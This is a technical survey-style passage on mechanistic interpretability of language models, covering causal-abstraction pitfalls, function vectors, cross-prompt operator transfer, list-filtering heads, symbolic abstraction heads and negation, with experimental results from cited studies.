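Restricting the map to linear functions doesn't guarantee a genuine variable either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a thought experiment in which a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number gains one extra neuron, which is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one. No other part of the model uses this neuron, so the model behaves exactly as before. But a direction halfway between the neuron and the model's own number direction links the two. Swapping the value along this direction from a sentence about a woman into "The man next to the counter" can push the verb from "is" towards "are". The swaps then fit an algorithm in which feminine subjects take plural verbs, although the model has never followed such a rule.

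The structure resembles the dormant pathway, except that the model constantly uses the output-changing direction for number, so a check for unusual activity may miss the problem. The spurious variable needs only one direction that separates the inputs and another that steers the output. Sutter, Yao and colleagues report that DAS finds such "parasite features" in pretrained models on syntactic agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account. They also concede that it is hard to define when two directions in a network operate independently, which makes it hard to prove that a given feature is a parasite.

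Another problem concerns variables that occupy several dimensions. Two training runs of a sparse autoencoder or a similar method might recover the same block of dimensions but describe it with different coordinates. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (October 2026), Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger ask whether an intervention on such a block means the same thing in both versions. They assume that an algorithm already fits the network, with one block for each variable, and that the researcher always replaces whole blocks. They prove that a change of coordinates is guaranteed to preserve every such fit if and only if it is an invertible change within each block followed by a reordering of the coordinates. The researcher must also keep track of which coordinates now belong to which variable.

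A small example shows why mixing blocks causes trouble. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, and the new coordinates are y₁, which is 1 when x₁ and x₂ differ and 0 otherwise, and y₂ = x₂. No single new coordinate holds x₁, so to set x₁ to 0, a researcher has to copy the current value of y₂ into y₁ instead of swapping in a fixed value. A change of coordinates that mixes blocks may preserve a particular algorithm, but it always breaks at least one other.

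Zaghw and colleagues also transferred interventions between independently trained autoencoders on a small synthetic dataset and found that the intended effects approximately survived. The result is useful for comparing features across training runs because it implies that whole blocks are the safe units to intervene on. It doesn't resolve the dilemma, because it assumes that the first fit between network and algorithm is correct. If that fit is spurious, the guarantee preserves the spurious fit in the new coordinates.

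### What a high score licenses

Wu and colleagues, who defend the method, describe a perfect IIA as showing that the algorithm is faithful to the network under the interventions performed. An IIA score should be reported with those interventions and the class of maps used to locate the variable. Suppose DAS finds one direction for a + b at the last token in layer 12, with an IIA of 0.95 on held-out numbers. This supports the claim that, for sums of this form and numbers in this range, the algorithm correctly predicts the results of 95% of the tested swaps when the variable is located using a rotation and one dimension.

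Even this doesn't show that the model has added a and b by layer 12. Suppose the site holds the two numbers separately, in two perpendicular dimensions of equal scale, and a later component adds them. With the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 7), a swap along the diagonal of those dimensions raises both numbers by 3, and the later component returns 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The same happens for any other base and source, because the map itself computes the sum by projecting onto the diagonal, as a linear probe can, whether or not the model has computed it.

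Further swaps at the same site can show whether a and b are still separately available there. If swapping along another direction changes only a, so that the model answers 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, then they are, and the addition may come later. If a + b can be swapped at that site, but swapping a or b alone works only in earlier layers, there is much stronger evidence that the model adds them in between.

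## Moving an operator into another prompt

Cross-prompt transfer tests whether an activation can change which operation the model carries out. The researcher takes an activation from a source prompt for operation A, puts it into a target prompt for operation B, and checks whether the model performs A on the target's arguments. Success would show that the activation carries an instruction to perform A that still works in a prompt for B. Probing, ablation and repairs within a single prompt can't show this.

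### The test and its controls

Suppose the source is "What is 6 plus 2?" and the target is "What is 9 minus 4?" Without a patch, the model answers the target with 5. If the patched activation carries a request to add, the answer should become 13 (9 + 4). If it carries the source's finished answer, the answer should become 8, and if it carries only the source's first number, the answer should become 2 (6 − 4).

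Researchers often use the same arguments in both prompts so that only the operation differs. But if both prompts contain 9 and 4, the model produces 13 whether it adds them or copies the source prompt's answer, so the researcher needs controls to tell the two apart.

| Control | What goes into the target | What it means if this works as well as the real patch |
|---|---|---|
| Same operation | An activation from a prompt that asks for the target's own operation in a different context | The patch moves general context, not the operation |
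| Same answer | An activation from a prompt that reaches the source's answer by another operation | The patch moves the answer |
| Own activation | The target's own clean activation, which should have no effect | The patching procedure disturbs the model |
| Random change | A random change as large as the real one | Any disturbance of that size has the effect |

In a June 2026 preprint, Quirke applies such controls to attention heads and also requires the patch to change which answer ranks first. A patch that raises the probability of A's answer from 1% to 3% triples it, but the model is still doing B.

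### Task vectors and function vectors

The test grew out of research on in-context learning, in which a model infers a task from examples in the prompt. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model can answer "Yellow". Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that the model compresses the examples into one vector representing the task. To extract it, they replaced the real query with a dummy such as "Plum" and saved the residual stream at the final arrow in a middle layer. They then gave the model only "Corn →" and overwrote the stream at the arrow with the saved vector. The vector can't already contain the answer for "Corn" because it was saved from a prompt with a different query.

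Across 18 tasks and seven models, this preserved about 80–90% of the models' accuracy with the examples in the prompt, compared with 10–20% when they had neither examples nor vector. Hendel and colleagues also ran an early version of the A-into-B test, in which they left the examples of one task in the prompt and inserted the vector for another.

| Task shown in the prompt | Task vector inserted | Accuracy on the prompt's task, unpatched | Accuracy on the inserted task, patched |
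|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | Convert to upper case | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Last item in a list | First item in a list | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Present to past tense | Present tense to "-ing" form | 0.96 | 0.95 |

These results show that the arrow position holds the task in a form that overrides the examples. They don't show which components put it there, because the patch replaces everything the model has computed at that position up to the patched layer.

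Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced the task to particular attention heads:

1. Average each head's output at the last token over many prompts that demonstrate the task correctly.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples so that they no longer demonstrate anything.
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompts, replace one head's output with its average, and measure how much the right answer's probability rises.
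4. Keep the heads with the largest average effect across tasks. For GPT-J, they kept 10 of 448.
5. Add up these heads' average outputs for one task. The sum is that task's function vector.
6. Add the vector to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the model.

The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, counting only queries that the model answers correctly when it sees ten examples.

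| Model | Shuffled examples (%) | With vector (%) | No examples (%) | With vector (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1 | 90.8 | 5.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5 | 90.7 | 6.7 | 57.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3 | 96.5 | 8.2 | 83.8 |

Todd and colleagues got better results from selected heads than from GPT-J's whole residual stream. Adding the average of the whole stream gave only 9.5% accuracy without examples. The antonym vector could produce antonyms even after a prompt for a synonym. After "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", GPT-J produced an antonym within five tokens 52.7% of the time with the vector and 2.4% without it.

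Todd and colleagues tested whether a function vector only favours a class of words, such as the names of capitals. They applied the logit lens to each vector and built a substitute that favoured the same top 100 tokens. The substitute for the antonym vector scored 4.8%, compared with 48.2% for the original. For country capitals, the substitute scored 58.1% and the original 83.2%. A preference for certain words could therefore explain much of the country-capital vector's effect but little of the antonym vector's.

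Some vectors can also be combined. Adding the vectors for "copy the last item" and "give the first item's capital", then subtracting the one for "copy the first item", should produce a vector for "give the last item's capital". GPT-J did this task with 60% accuracy using the combined vector, compared with 15% using a vector extracted directly for the task and 32% using ten examples. The same method reached only 7% for the last item's antonym.

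The vectors had much less effect in late layers, which suggests that later components carry out the operation. A function vector is therefore closer to an instruction that selects an operator than to the operator itself. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) found further evidence for this in six models. Across 12 tasks, the vectors worked best where the model already did fairly well without them, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.87, so they seem to redirect abilities the model already has.

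Nadaf also moved vectors between eight differently worded templates for each task. In Llama 3.1 8B, changing the template lowered accuracy by less than 0.10 on plurals, antonyms and past tenses, and by 0.176 on English-to-Spanish translation. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the best layer and insertion strength for each case.

### Causal heads and invariant heads

Those templates all ask for a free answer. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) made larger changes to the format. They wrote prompts for seven relations, such as antonyms and cause and effect, in open-ended English, open-ended French and English multiple choice. They ranked the attention heads of four Llama and Qwen models in two ways. The first ranking used causal effect, measured much as Todd and colleagues had done. For the second, they compared a head's outputs on every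 pair of prompts and checked whether the outputs were more similar when the prompts shared a relation, whatever the format.

In every model, the two rankings had none of their top five heads in common. They overlap more further down. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two top-100 lists share 28 heads, about three times as many as expected by chance.

Opiełka and colleagues summed the outputs of the top causal heads to make function vectors, and the outputs of the top invariant heads to make "concept vectors". A relation's function vector from open-ended prompts was nearly perpendicular to its function vector from multiple-choice prompts. To compare the vectors' effects, the researchers wrote prompts with three examples of one relation followed by two English-to-French translations. When the first relation was antonyms and the query was "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave the French translation a higher probability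 than "sweet", which got only 2%. The table shows the token whose probability each antonym vector raised most, with the increase in percentage points.

| Prompts the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open-ended French | Start of a French antonym, +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| English multiple choice | An opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

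On this evidence, the concept vector looks more like "antonym" and the function vector more like "antonym in this format". But concept vectors had almost no effect on prompts without examples, so they seem to strengthen a relation already in the prompt. Patching between formats also consistently identified function-vector heads, never concept-vector heads. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the invariant heads may detect the relation while the causal heads apply it, or that the invariant heads may be a backup. Either way, finding invariance in one head and causal effect in another doesn't show that a single operator has both properties.

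### A stress test of attention heads

Quirke tested whether heads that pass the usual tests also pass a cross-prompt transfer test. He used instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, with 25 prompts in each of five families: arithmetic, comparison, properties of digits, dates and clock times. For each model and family, he zeroed individual heads and ranked them by selective damage.

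He then restored the removed activations at either the prompt's tokens or the answer's. If restoring a head's activations at the prompt's tokens repairs the damage, the head acts before the model starts to answer, so it may carry the request. The full transfer test, with matched controls, covered roughly 8 of the 15 combinations of model and family.

The results for clock times in Qwen looked promising. Removing the five selected heads lowered the right answer's log-probability by 1.875 nats (units of the natural logarithm), which cuts a probability to about 15% of its original value. The drop was at most 0.486 nats in every other family. For the leading head, head 0 in layer 0, restoring the activation at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage from removing the head, while restoring it at the answer's tokens repaired only 6%.

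Quirke then moved this head's activation from prompts that add hours to prompts that subtract them. The source prompt's answer rose by 1.209 nats, making it more than three times as likely. In a control where the source and target prompts used the same operation, the source prompt's answer rose by 1.338 nats. Subtracting the control leaves −0.129 nats, so none of the rise can be attributed to the operation. Impossible answers also became more likely. These results are less surprising given that the head is in the first layer, where it receives only token embeddings and can pass on little more than a mixture of the prompt's words.

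The other candidates that he reports on failed too, mostly because moving their activations did almost nothing.

| Model and family | Head | Damage repaired at the prompt's tokens | Change in source answer (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | Layer 0, head 0 | 0.82 | +1.209 |
| Llama, digits | Layer 0, head 5 | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparison | Layer 8, head 11 | 0.95 | −0.210 |
| Llama, comparison | Layer 6, head 4 | 1.04 | −0.015 |
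| Mistral, dates | Layer 25, head 12 | 1.02 | +0.001 |
| Mistral, comparison | Layer 8, head 1 | 0.95 | +0.126 |

The Mistral comparison head had some effect, but its same-operation control moved the scores by a similar amount. In an experiment on Qwen, Quirke found a set of directions in one head that represents ordered choices such as "largest" and "smallest". Adding the corresponding change at a later layer raised the score of the source's answer by 0.222 nats, but it changed none of the answers on ten prompts where the model was close to undecided. Same-answer controls could also have a comparable effect.

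He also tried a direction in Qwen's residual stream instead of a head. In problems of the form (a ± b) × c, the model's activations clearly distinguished plus from minus. But adding the difference between the plus and minus activations never produced the other operation's answer, in 32 attempts to change plus to minus and 32 to change minus to plus. This puts the true success rate for each change below about 11% with 95% confidence. The result was the same for (a ± b) + c. In the multiplication problems, however, one of the two changes barely affected the output, so little can be concluded from its failure.

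### What a failed transfer leaves open

A transfer can fail because the activation doesn't carry the operation, or because the method can't move it. Quirke ran two positive controls, tests where the method should succeed. In one, he added a function vector to Qwen prompts that didn't specify the comparison, and the success rate rose from 0.267 to 0.800. When the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite comparison, the same vector had a success rate of zero. This control shows that the method can supply a missing instruction, but not that it can override one.

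One experiment used two-layer transformers trained from three random seeds to add and subtract modulo 10. All three models learned the task perfectly, but only one held the requested operation in a compact state in the residual stream. In that model, adding the average difference between the states for the two operations raised the rate of answers switched to the other operation from 0.04 to 0.94. The most effective random change of the same size reached 0.33. Results for the other two models are inconclusive because neither had a strong compact state to move.

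Neither control matches the main experiment, which moves the output of attention heads in a large model given an explicit instruction. The failures therefore don't prove that the operator is absent. It could be in the MLP blocks, or in several heads that only work together. The results for individual heads also lack confidence intervals and come from small sets of prompts with fixed templates.

Hendel and colleagues did override one task with another, but they replaced the entire residual stream at a token and used prompts that conveyed the task only through examples. Either difference could explain why their method worked when most of the head patches had little effect.

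Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, reports partial success in moving operators between prompts in Qwen2.5 7B. The operations included "next" and "previous" on the numbers 0 to 15 and the letters a to p. For each number, Shan subtracted the activation under "next" from the activation under "previous", then added the difference to a "next" prompt about a letter five places further along. For example, the difference for 3 was added to a prompt asking for the letter after "i". If the operator transfers, the model's answer should shift from "j" towards "h", which the model can't get by copying from the number prompts.

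On a scale where 0 is the unpatched model and 1 is the model's normal preference under "previous", the patch scored 0.554. Random changes of equal size averaged about 0.03, but patching in the difference between a wrong pair of operations scored about 0.29, so roughly half the effect is specific to the right pair. The study had only three operations, so a wrong pair could still push the model away from "next" or towards "previous", and this control may be stricter than it looks. The score measures shifts in log-probability, not how often the answer changed, so it doesn't meet Quirke's standard.

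This was the only one of 36 combinations of wording, domains and operations to pass both rounds of testing. Shan tested a transfer only if the model performed both operations accurately. Twelve combinations qualified for the first round and six for the second, so most of the other 35 were not tested in both rounds.

### Is portability a fair demand?

Moving a component's output into another prompt is a reasonable test if the component supposedly selects an operation, but not if it supposedly performs one. Suppose a head sends a "plus" signal to an MLP block, which then adds two numbers. Moving the head's output into another prompt could make the model add there, but moving the block's output would only move the sum. The block would fail the test even though it does the adding. Researchers could instead test the block by changing the signal and the numbers it receives and checking its output.

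Even a signal that selects an operation may work only in certain contexts. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extracted function vectors from both written instructions and examples, and found that the two kinds depend on sets of heads that only partly overlap. A model might therefore have several signals for the same operation, each suited to one way of asking for it.

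The signal that transfers may also exist only briefly. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) could decode the task from tokens throughout a prompt in Gemma 3 models. But the activations that made the model do the task in another prompt formed reliably only at certain tokens, especially the colon just before an answer. For two tasks that involved counting the colours or fruits in a short list, the vectors recovered less than half of the accuracy that the models reached with 32 examples. Li and colleagues suggest that such tasks may need the model to keep track of more information than one local vector can hold. The models improved considerably at counting with more examples, so the poor transfer doesn't show that they don't count.

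These findings are a good reason not to require transfer between every pair of prompts, but some failures should still count against a claim about an operator. Quirke matched his source and target prompts in template, answer format and candidate answers, so a change of format can't explain why the heads failed to transfer the operator. If a head carries "add" in clock-time prompts, its activation should have some effect specific to addition in another clock-time prompt. A claim about an operator should hold at least across the domain it names.

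Competition from the target's own instruction is a better explanation for failures in matched prompts, because other heads may keep passing that instruction on after the researcher has replaced one of them. Moving all the suspected heads together would reduce this problem, as would removing the instruction from the target. Researchers have moved a list filter's condition from one prompt to another, so transfer between explicit instructions is possible in at least some cases. Before treating a failure as evidence against an operator, a researcher should show that the same method can transfer a known operation at the same site and against an equally explicit instruction.

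## Worked cases of list filtering and abstract rules

Many programming languages have a "filter" function, which takes a list and a predicate (a yes-or-no condition such as "is a fruit") and returns the items that meet the condition. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) argue that language models have learned a similar operator. They worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B, using prompts that list a few items, such as a bus, a peach and a scooter, and then ask for the fruit.

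They claim that certain attention heads in the middle layers hold the predicate in their query at the last token. The key at each list item carries information about what the item is, so the dot product is high for items that meet the condition and the head attends to them. Other explanations would produce the same attention pattern. The query might hold the answer itself, since "peach" resembles other fruits, or it might hold the answer's place in the list. Earlier layers might also have already marked the peach as the answer, so that the head only has to attend to the mark.

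### Moving a predicate between lists

To separate these explanations, Sen Sharma and colleagues moved queries from one prompt to another. In the source prompt, the task is to find the fruit in one list. In the destination prompt, the task is to find the vehicle in a second list, which shares no items with the first but also contains a fruit. They saved an attention head's query at the source's last token and inserted it into the same head at the destination's last token. The head's attention moved from the vehicle to the fruit in the second list. The keys and values still came from the destination prompt, so the patch changed only the criterion the head used to select an item.

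Patching one head was often too weak to change the model's answer, because the other heads kept looking for the vehicle and backup mechanisms could offset the change. The researchers therefore learned a mask, as some circuit searches do, to choose which heads to patch together. With a mask value m of 0 or 1, each head's query became

m × source query + (1 − m) × destination query

They then trained the mask values to minimise

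−(logit of the target) + (average logit of the other items) + 0.02 × (sum of the mask values)

The target is the destination item that meets the source's condition, in this case the fruit. Training selected 79 heads, about 1.5% of the model's heads.

To score the heads, the researchers counted how often the patch made the target the most probable item in the list. For object categories such as fruits and vehicles, this happened on 86.3% of prompts, compared with 0% when they patched 79 random heads. The source prompt's answer never appeared in the destination list, so copying it could not produce a success. The high score on object categories is not surprising, because the mask was trained to produce this result. The same 79 heads' score of 83.6% on questions about people's professions is better evidence, because the training did not include those questions.

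When the source prompt asked for a fruit but its list contained none, the patch still scored 0.80, so the query doesn't need to hold a particular answer. It does hold some information about the answer's position, since averaging the query over source prompts with the answer in different places raised the scores by 7 to 10 points. The 0.863 score includes this averaging. Marks left by earlier layers can't explain the result, because nothing in the destination prompt asks for a fruit.

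The key-swap test checks the other half of the claim, that the keys carry the items' properties. The researchers inserted the fruit query as before, but also swapped the fruit's key with that of an unrelated item, such as a watch. If the head matches the query against the keys, it should now attend to the watch, and the model should answer "watch". It did so on 432 of 552 prompts, a score of 0.783. This is strong evidence because "watch" is the wrong answer to the question in either prompt, and only the proposed mechanism predicts it.

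### How general is the filter?

The table shows how well the heads found using questions about object categories worked on other kinds of question. The researchers repeated the search in Gemma 2 27B, and the second column gives those results.

| What the question asks for | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|
| An object of a given category | 0.863 | 0.824 |
| A person with a given profession | 0.836 | 0.770 |
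| A landmark in a given country | 0.576 | 0.410 |
| A person of a given nationality | 0.504 | 0.305 |
| A word that rhymes with a given word | 0.041 | 0.018 |

The middling scores for landmarks and nationalities may arise because the model hasn't recalled the relevant facts by the time it reaches the end of the list. A line before the list telling Llama to recall each person's nationality raised the nationality score from 0.504 to 0.625, and a similar line for landmarks raised the landmark score to 0.670. The failure on rhymes looks more fundamental, because the heads' attention also failed to pick out the right items when the question concerned spelling or alphabetical order. The mechanism seems to work only with the meanings of words.

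Within that limit, it is robust. In Gemma, moving queries between prompts in English, Spanish, French, Hindi and Thai gave scores of 0.76 to 0.85 for every pair of languages. In Llama, the score stayed close to 0.8 when the list contained seven wrong items.

Sen Sharma and colleagues also tested whether the model needs these heads. They located heads separately for six tasks and then restricted those heads so that the last token could attend only to the first token of the text. The intact model answered all the test prompts correctly.

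| Task | Heads removed | Accuracy without them (%) | Accuracy without random heads (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the one match | 79 | 22.5 | 99.6 |
| Give the letter of the match | 45 | 0.4 | 100 |
| Name the first match | 81 | 13.1 | 97.3 |
| Name the last match | 145 | 9.2 | 99.4 |
| Count the matches | 64 | 89.8 | 99.2 |
| Say whether there is a match | 21 | 98.6 | 99.2 |

The model clearly depends on the heads when it has to select an item. Removing 79 function-vector heads instead left accuracy at 88.3%. This is a stricter control than removing random heads, because function-vector heads are also concentrated in the middle layers. Only 7 heads belong to both sets. On the multiple-choice task, the ablation reduced accuracy to 0.4%, although a model that could no longer tell which of six options matched would still guess correctly about 17% of the time. This suggests that the ablation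 may do more than disable a filter.

Counting and checking for a match fit the comparison to programming less well. A programmer would normally filter the list and then count the remaining items or check whether there are any, but the model seems to do both tasks largely without these heads. Heads found on the selection tasks also failed to transfer a predicate in counting prompts, although heads found on counting worked to some extent for selection. Even the heads found on checking for a match had little effect on that task.

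The researchers also tried to build new predicates by arithmetic. They added the query for "find the fruit" to the query for "find the vehicle" and patched the sum into a prompt with a third question. The model chose the item that was either a fruit or a vehicle on 65% of prompts (334 of 512). They call this a logical "or", but each list contained only one item that met either condition, which makes the test easy to pass. Suppose an item scores 5 against a query it matches and 0 against any other. If the queries for "French" and "actor" are added, a French singer scores 5 and a French actor scores 10, so a softmax over the two gives the actor more than 99% of the attention. A true "or" would score both equally. The result shows that one query can select for two properties at once, but the model may never combine predicates this way on its own.

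### Match flags when the question comes first

The effect almost disappears when the question comes before the list. In Gemma, moving a query between two question-first prompts scored only 0.055, although both models answer correctly about 99% of the time in either order.

Sen Sharma and colleagues explain this with a second mechanism. When the question comes first, the model can check each item as it processes it and store the result, which the researchers call a match flag, in the activations there. At the end, the model only has to find the flagged item. This doesn't work when the question comes last, because the activations at "peach" can't reflect a request for a fruit that the model hasn't processed yet.

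The first test removed the flags by replacing all the activations at each item's tokens with activations for the same words in neutral text that asked no question. Accuracy fell to 46.1% when the question came first, but stayed at 96.1% when it came last. The second figure is a control, which shows that the replacement doesn't prevent the model from recognising the items.

They then moved a flag to the wrong item. In a question-first prompt, they replaced each item's activations with those from another prompt that contained the same item but asked a different question. They chose these questions so that only one item matched the question in its source prompt, and that item was a wrong answer to the prompt being tested. They also replaced the residual stream at the last two tokens, one layer at a time, with that of a prompt asking yet another question. When they did this in the early layers,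 where it has little effect by itself, the model consistently chose the flagged item. When the question came last, moving the flags had almost no effect.

These experiments show that the model uses question-dependent information stored at the items. They don't isolate the flag, because each patch replaces everything at an item's tokens in every layer. The model also has another way to answer, possibly through the filter heads themselves, since 46.1% is well above guessing. In Llama, queries from question-first prompts still scored 0.398 when inserted into question-last prompts, so these queries hold some of the predicate even when the model relies mainly on flags.

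The forum post *“Correct Answer Features” Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities* reports that Llama models use nearly the same attention heads for multiple-choice questions whether the question comes before or after the options. It concludes that stored marks on the correct answer are unlikely to be the main mechanism. The two findings may be compatible, because the same head could use a predicate in one case and a flag in the other, and a list of shared heads wouldn't show this difference.

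There is therefore good evidence that some heads in Llama and Gemma models hold a predicate in their queries when the condition concerns meaning, the question follows the list and the task is to pick an item. That is narrower than the word "general" in the paper's title suggests. "Filter" also overstates what was tested, because a filter returns every match and most of the tests had only one. "Category-selection heads" would fit the evidence better. It is unclear whether the heads pass on the item, its position or both. When Sen Sharma and colleagues patched the heads' outputs between prompts that listed the same items in different orders, the model favoured both the source prompt's answer and the item in that answer's old position.

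### Rules about arbitrary tokens

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked for an operator that, unlike filter heads, doesn't depend on what words mean. Each prompt contains two complete groups of three tokens and a third group that lacks its last token. All the groups in a prompt follow the same rule, either ABA (the last token repeats the first) or ABB (the last token repeats the second). For example, after "dog cat dog, sun hat sun, red box", the answer is "red". The actual prompts used random tokens from the vocabulary, so the model couldn't rely on associations between words. Llama 3 70B completed 95% of them correctly.

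The researchers propose that the model treats A and B as variables and works in three stages, each carried out by a different kind of attention head.

| Kind of head | Layers | Where it should attend | Proposed function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | Early | From the third token of each example to the token it repeats | Replace the token with its variable, A or B |
| Symbolic induction | Middle | From the end of the prompt to the third token of each example | Predict which variable comes next |
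| Retrieval | Late | From the end of the prompt to the matching token in the unfinished group | Replace the variable with its token |

To find the heads, they patched activations between two types of prompt pair, designed to separate variables from tokens.

| Prompt | Rule | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. dog cat dog, sun hat sun, red box | ABA | red |
| 2. cat dog dog, hat sun sun, box red | ABB | red |
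| 3. dog cat dog, sun hat sun, box red | ABA | box |

Prompts 1 and 2 have the same answer, and their examples end in the same words, "dog" and "sun". They differ only in the variable, since these words are A in one prompt and B in the other. If a head's output carries the variable, patching it from prompt 2 into prompt 1 should change the answer to "box", which neither prompt gives by itself. If the output carries a word, the answer should stay "red". Prompt 3 has the same variable as prompt 1 but a different answer token, so patching from prompt 3 into prompt 1 should leave the answer as "red" if the output carries the variable and change it if the output carries a word.

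The score was the change in the logit difference between the expected answer and the original one. Variables had an effect at the third token of each example in early layers and at the end of the prompt in middle layers. Tokens had an effect at the end of the prompt in later layers. The proposal predicts this order, and the selected heads also attended largely to the positions listed for them in the table.

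Individual heads had modest effects. In an extended version of the paper, Yang and colleagues plot scores that reach roughly 0.5 for symbol abstraction heads, 1.0 for symbolic induction heads and 1.2 for retrieval heads. A change of 1.0 multiplies the ratio of the expected answer's probability to the original answer's by about 2.7, which may not be enough to change the model's output.

### Are the variables abstract?

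Later layers should receive the same representation of a variable whatever token it stands for. Yang and colleagues tested this by comparing the outputs of the ten best heads of each kind across 40 sets of tokens. The outputs of symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads were most alike when the prompts required the same variable, even if the tokens differed, while those of retrieval heads were most alike when the token was the same. But symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads also produced somewhat more similar outputs for matching tokens, so their variables are not perfectly abstract. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the model as approximating symbol processing.

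They also removed heads one by one, starting with the highest-scoring. For all three kinds, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. In the control, they removed the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers, and had to remove almost every head in the model to do the same damage. This control is too weak because it removes the heads least involved in the task. They also didn't test unrelated tasks, so the experiment shows that the selected heads are necessary but not that they are specialised.

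The extended version covers 13 models and adds analogies between strings of letters and between words. It reports robust evidence of the three kinds of head in the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, but unclear results for GPT-2. The mechanism is therefore not limited to one model or to ABA and ABB.

### What makes these heads emerge

*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* is by Li and Webb (2026), and Webb is also an author of the earlier paper. They trained transformers the size of GPT-2 small from scratch on the ABA and ABB task, with one example before the unfinished group. Three heads in the first layer had the attention, outputs and response to patching that match the description of symbol abstraction heads.

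The other two kinds of head did not appear. Instead, the network seemed to keep the two tokens of the unfinished group in separate parts of the residual stream and gradually rotate them, depending on the rule, until the output could read the right one. The task can therefore be solved without the full three-stage mechanism, and a model that has symbol abstraction heads may not have the other two kinds.

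Li and Webb used a flip rate to measure how strongly a network relied on an abstract variable. At the third token of the example, they subtracted the average activation for ABA prompts and added the average for ABB prompts, or the reverse. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the network then gave exactly the answer the other rule requires. This is stricter than measuring a change in logits. They found that the flip rate depended on the variety of the training data.

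| What they varied | Least varied data | Flip rate (%) | Most varied data | Flip rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of training prompts | 200 | About 0 | 100,000 or more | 100 |
| Number of different tokens | 50 | 0 | 500 or more | Close to 100 |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5 | 10 | 95 |
| Share of tokens that always had the same role | All | About 0 | None | 98 |

The networks with 200 training prompts had failed to learn the task. The other low flip rates are more interesting because those networks answered ordinary test prompts correctly. For instance, when every token always had the same role in training, a network could learn which tokens were As and which were Bs. Networks trained this way with only 100 different tokens failed when Li and Webb reversed the roles, which showed that they had relied on this shortcut.

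The solution can also change during training. With 50 or 100 different tokens, the networks first solved the task without an abstract variable, but their flip rate rose sharply long after accuracy had levelled off. With 50 tokens, a much smaller two-layer network had a flip rate of 96% as soon as it had learned the task. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) also reports that a two-layer model can learn abstract templates, through a mechanism called an abstraction head.

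Li and Webb got a flip rate of 100% even from a plain MLP, which has no attention heads. They conclude that varied data matters more than architecture for producing symbolic mechanisms. But the flip rate may detect something simpler than variables. In this task, the third token is A under one rule and B under the other, so the difference between the average activations also encodes which rule applies. A network that stored only a label for the rule, regardless of the tokens, would pass the test. Li and Webb had to add the difference to the plain MLP's whole hidden state, because it has no separate stream for each token.

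### How far the three names fit

The same ambiguity affects the name "symbol abstraction". In both rules, A is always the first token of a group and B is always the second, so "the next variable is A" and "copy the first token" are equivalent on every ABA and ABB prompt. Yang and colleagues propose that the heads build the variable from a token's position within its group. The evidence supports a signal that is mostly independent of the tokens and determines which of them later layers repeat. A researcher could test whether this signal works as a variable by changing the order of the roles in the unfinished group so that A no longer comes first.

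The name "retrieval" fits those heads better, because they attend to the token that the model is about to produce, their outputs resemble that token, and patching them changes which token the model favours. The name implies little more than this. The full proposal also requires the model to have linked each variable to its token, and Yang and colleagues assume that it has, based on earlier work.

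"Symbolic induction" is the strongest claim and has the least support. Yang and colleagues show that these heads differ from ordinary induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. A head's score on this task hardly correlates with its tendency to act like an ordinary induction head (r = 0.13). It correlates strongly with the head's contribution to function vectors (r = 0.82), so these are largely heads that researchers already knew to carry a task inferred from examples. Yang and colleagues suggest that function vectors may come from induction over variables. But their prompts always stop just before the third token, so a head could succeed by copying the role of the third token in the examples, without following the sequence. Longer patterns that stop at different points would distinguish induction from this kind of copying, because a head that performs induction should change its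 prediction according to where the pattern stops.

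## Worked cases of negation and addition

In the textbook definitions, "not Y" covers everything outside Y, and a + b has exactly one right answer. Researchers have located parts of language models that negation and addition depend on, but their descriptions of what those parts compute differ widely.

### Right direction, wrong answer

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, put 162 questions into four templates each, making 648 pairs of prompts. A typical pair is "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Each prompt has one designated answer, in this case "frog" for the first and "dog" for the second.

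They measured two things. Negative accuracy is the share of negated prompts on which "dog" gets a higher logit than "frog". Sensitivity is the share of pairs for which

logit(dog) − logit(frog) after "not" > logit(dog) − logit(frog) after "indeed"

Suppose the difference is −4 after "indeed" and −1 after "not". The negation has made "dog" about 20 times more likely relative to "frog", so the pair counts towards sensitivity. But "frog" is still more likely than "dog", so the model's answer to the negated prompt is wrong.

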